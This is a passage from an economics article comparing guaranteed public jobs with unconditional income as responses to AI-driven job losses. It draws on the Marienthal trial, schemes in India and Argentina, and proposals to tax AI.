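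Of 112 eligible people, 80 found work. A new social enterprise hired 45 of them for projects such as renovating furniture, tending public gardens and helping elderly residents. Another 22 joined ordinary employers, and the state paid all their labour costs for three months and 66% for the next nine. The other 13 found ordinary jobs without a subsidy. Participation was voluntary, but nobody turned down an offer they received after the two months of preparatory training.

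Kasy and Lehner paired the first 62 participants and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. Two months into their jobs, the early starters had about €392 more income a month than the others. They were more active and felt more recognised by other people, though their health was no better.

Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people in other towns. Subsidised jobs account for about 93% of the difference. The scheme therefore mostly replaced unemployment with publicly funded work, as intended.

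Guaranteed jobs might have displaced ordinary ones, for example if the social enterprise had taken customers from local gardeners. Kasy and Lehner calculate that if every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from 3% to 4.5%. They found no systematic rise, but the trial was too small to rule out some displacement. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point, and roughly three in ten comparison towns had a relative fall at least as large without a scheme.

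*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version accepted by a journal, reports that the job guarantee had a net cost of €237 per participant per month and raised participants' monthly income by €102. The 2025 draft had found that income rose by as much as costs. The net cost was low because the state would otherwise have paid participants benefits. In the draft, total spending was €1,092 a month per participant, against €850 per similar person elsewhere. The net cost would be much higher for people who receive no benefits.

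A larger Austrian scheme offered up to two years of fully subsidised work to long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, compared people just above and just below the age limit. They found that taking part raised unsubsidised employment by 43 percentage points two years after the scheme ended, with no sign that others lost jobs. Most of the gain came from moves to new firms and industries. This suggests that participants were already employable before the scheme, but few employers had given them a chance.

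Poorer countries have run far larger schemes. A 2005 law in India promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Kasy and Lehner cite research by Muralidharan and colleagues, who found that a reform of the scheme brought large benefits to the local economy and did not crowd out private jobs. A likely explanation is that farmers had been paying labourers less than their work was worth, so the scheme forced them to pay more without making labourers too expensive to hire.

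Argentina showed how quickly a government can offer people work. After its economy collapsed, the Jefes programme of 2002 offered unemployed heads of households 150 pesos a month for about 20 hours of work a week, and about two million people had joined by the following year. The pay was very low, and the scheme shrank as the economy recovered.

In all these places, private employers still wanted most workers. Supporters of job guarantees have usually seen them as a reserve of workers that grows in recessions and shrinks in booms. If private demand for labour fell permanently, the reserve would not shrink, and the people in it would need careers rather than temporary projects. The Austrian trials also helped people whom employers tend to avoid. The first participants in Gramatneusiedl had been out of work for an average of more than four of the previous ten years. A software developer who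 lost a job to AI last month might want a guarantee to offer something very different.

### A job or an income

The state could support people whom firms don't hire by giving them money instead of jobs. In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Kasy and Lehner set out the argument that an unconditional payment leaves people free to work, study or look after their parents, whereas requiring them to work can only take options away.

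Suppose the state in the invented town pays the 60 jobless people $10 for each hour they would have worked, which costs $600 an hour. Hiring them at $15 an hour, plus $2 an hour each for supervision, costs $1,020 an hour, but they provide care worth $420, so the net cost is also $600. Taxpayers would be equally well off either way, so the better policy depends on whether the 60 would rather have $10 an hour and their time or $15 an hour and a job.

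If machines learn to provide equally good care for $3 an hour, the work of the 60 people is worth at most $180 an hour, and hiring them costs at least a net $840 an hour. Better machines therefore strengthen the case for paying people an income instead of hiring them, unless the job is valuable to the people who do it or their customers prefer a person.

Kasy and Lehner think jobs do have such value for some people. Besides a wage, a job can give structure to the day, contact with others and a recognised place in society. They expect the long-term unemployed to gain most from a guaranteed job, and other people to gain more from the freedom that money gives. German recipients of €1,200 a month, for example, reported a greater sense of purpose. The payments barely changed how many of them had jobs, though slightly more worked part-time. Kasy and Lehner therefore see the two policies as complementary,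 and add that neither carries much stigma if everyone is entitled to it.

The value that Gramatneusiedl's participants got from work might not last in an economy where machines could do the same jobs better. Someone who repairs a neighbour's chair may feel less useful if everyone knows that a robot could have done it for a tenth of the cost and that the state invented the job to keep them busy. Much public work, such as keeping an old person company, would avoid this problem as long as people wanted a human to do it.

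AI companies and their critics disagree about whether financial support or jobs should come first. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) concentrates on financial support because that is the easier problem to solve, but also says society should keep looking for ways to maintain full employment. The Sling, a website on competition policy, argues that if AI causes huge job losses, the remedy must include replacement jobs, not only payments. It calls for a large federal jobs programme, partly so that graduates have more employers to choose from. Anthropic has an interest in a remedy that doesn't limit the use of AI, but a jobs programme funded by general taxes wouldn't limit it either.

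### Paying for public jobs when wages shrink

Many governments rely heavily on taxes on wages, so automation could reduce their revenue just when more people need public jobs. The effect on revenue depends on how they tax owners. On the invented island of 100 adults, machines doubled total income to $20 million, of which 60 workers received $9 million and owners $11 million. If the state taxes wages at 30% and owners' income at 15%, its revenue rises from $2.4 million to $4.35 million, but falls from 24% to 22% of total income.

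Hiring the 40 jobless islanders at the old wage of $60,000 would cost $2.4 million, and $720,000 of that would come back as tax on their wages. The extra revenue of $1.95 million would cover the rest. But if owners could hide half their income from the tax, the state would be about $550,000 short. Raising enough money therefore depends mainly on whether governments can tax the owners of machines.

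Several recent American proposals would tax AI directly. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, writes in The American Prospect that a new AI tax should slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme like Franklin Roosevelt's in the 1930s. But the more such a tax slows automation, the less money it raises. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, a tax of $30 a day on each automated task reduces the number of tasks automated from 65 in every 100 to 35. For every 100 tasks, the tax would raise $1,050 a day, enough to hire about ten of the 35 replaced workers at their old pay of $100 a day.

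Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California published the most detailed plan, *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026). Steyer promised a well-paid job with benefits to every Californian affected by AI, paid for partly by a "token tax" of a fraction of a cent on each unit of data that AI processes. The jobs would include modernising the electricity grid, building homes and reducing wildfire risk, and the state would also support work in health care and education.

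A token tax would fall on all corporate use of AI, whether or not it replaced anyone, and companies might be able to avoid it by running their AI in other states. Deciding who qualifies for a guaranteed job would also be hard. A call-centre worker whose employer replaced her with a chatbot clearly would. But a graduate whom no firm hired may never know whether AI was the reason, and a cook may have lost his job because the office workers who used to eat at his restaurant lost theirs. A guarantee open to everyone would avoid these disputes, but it would cost more and could attract people who already have private jobs.
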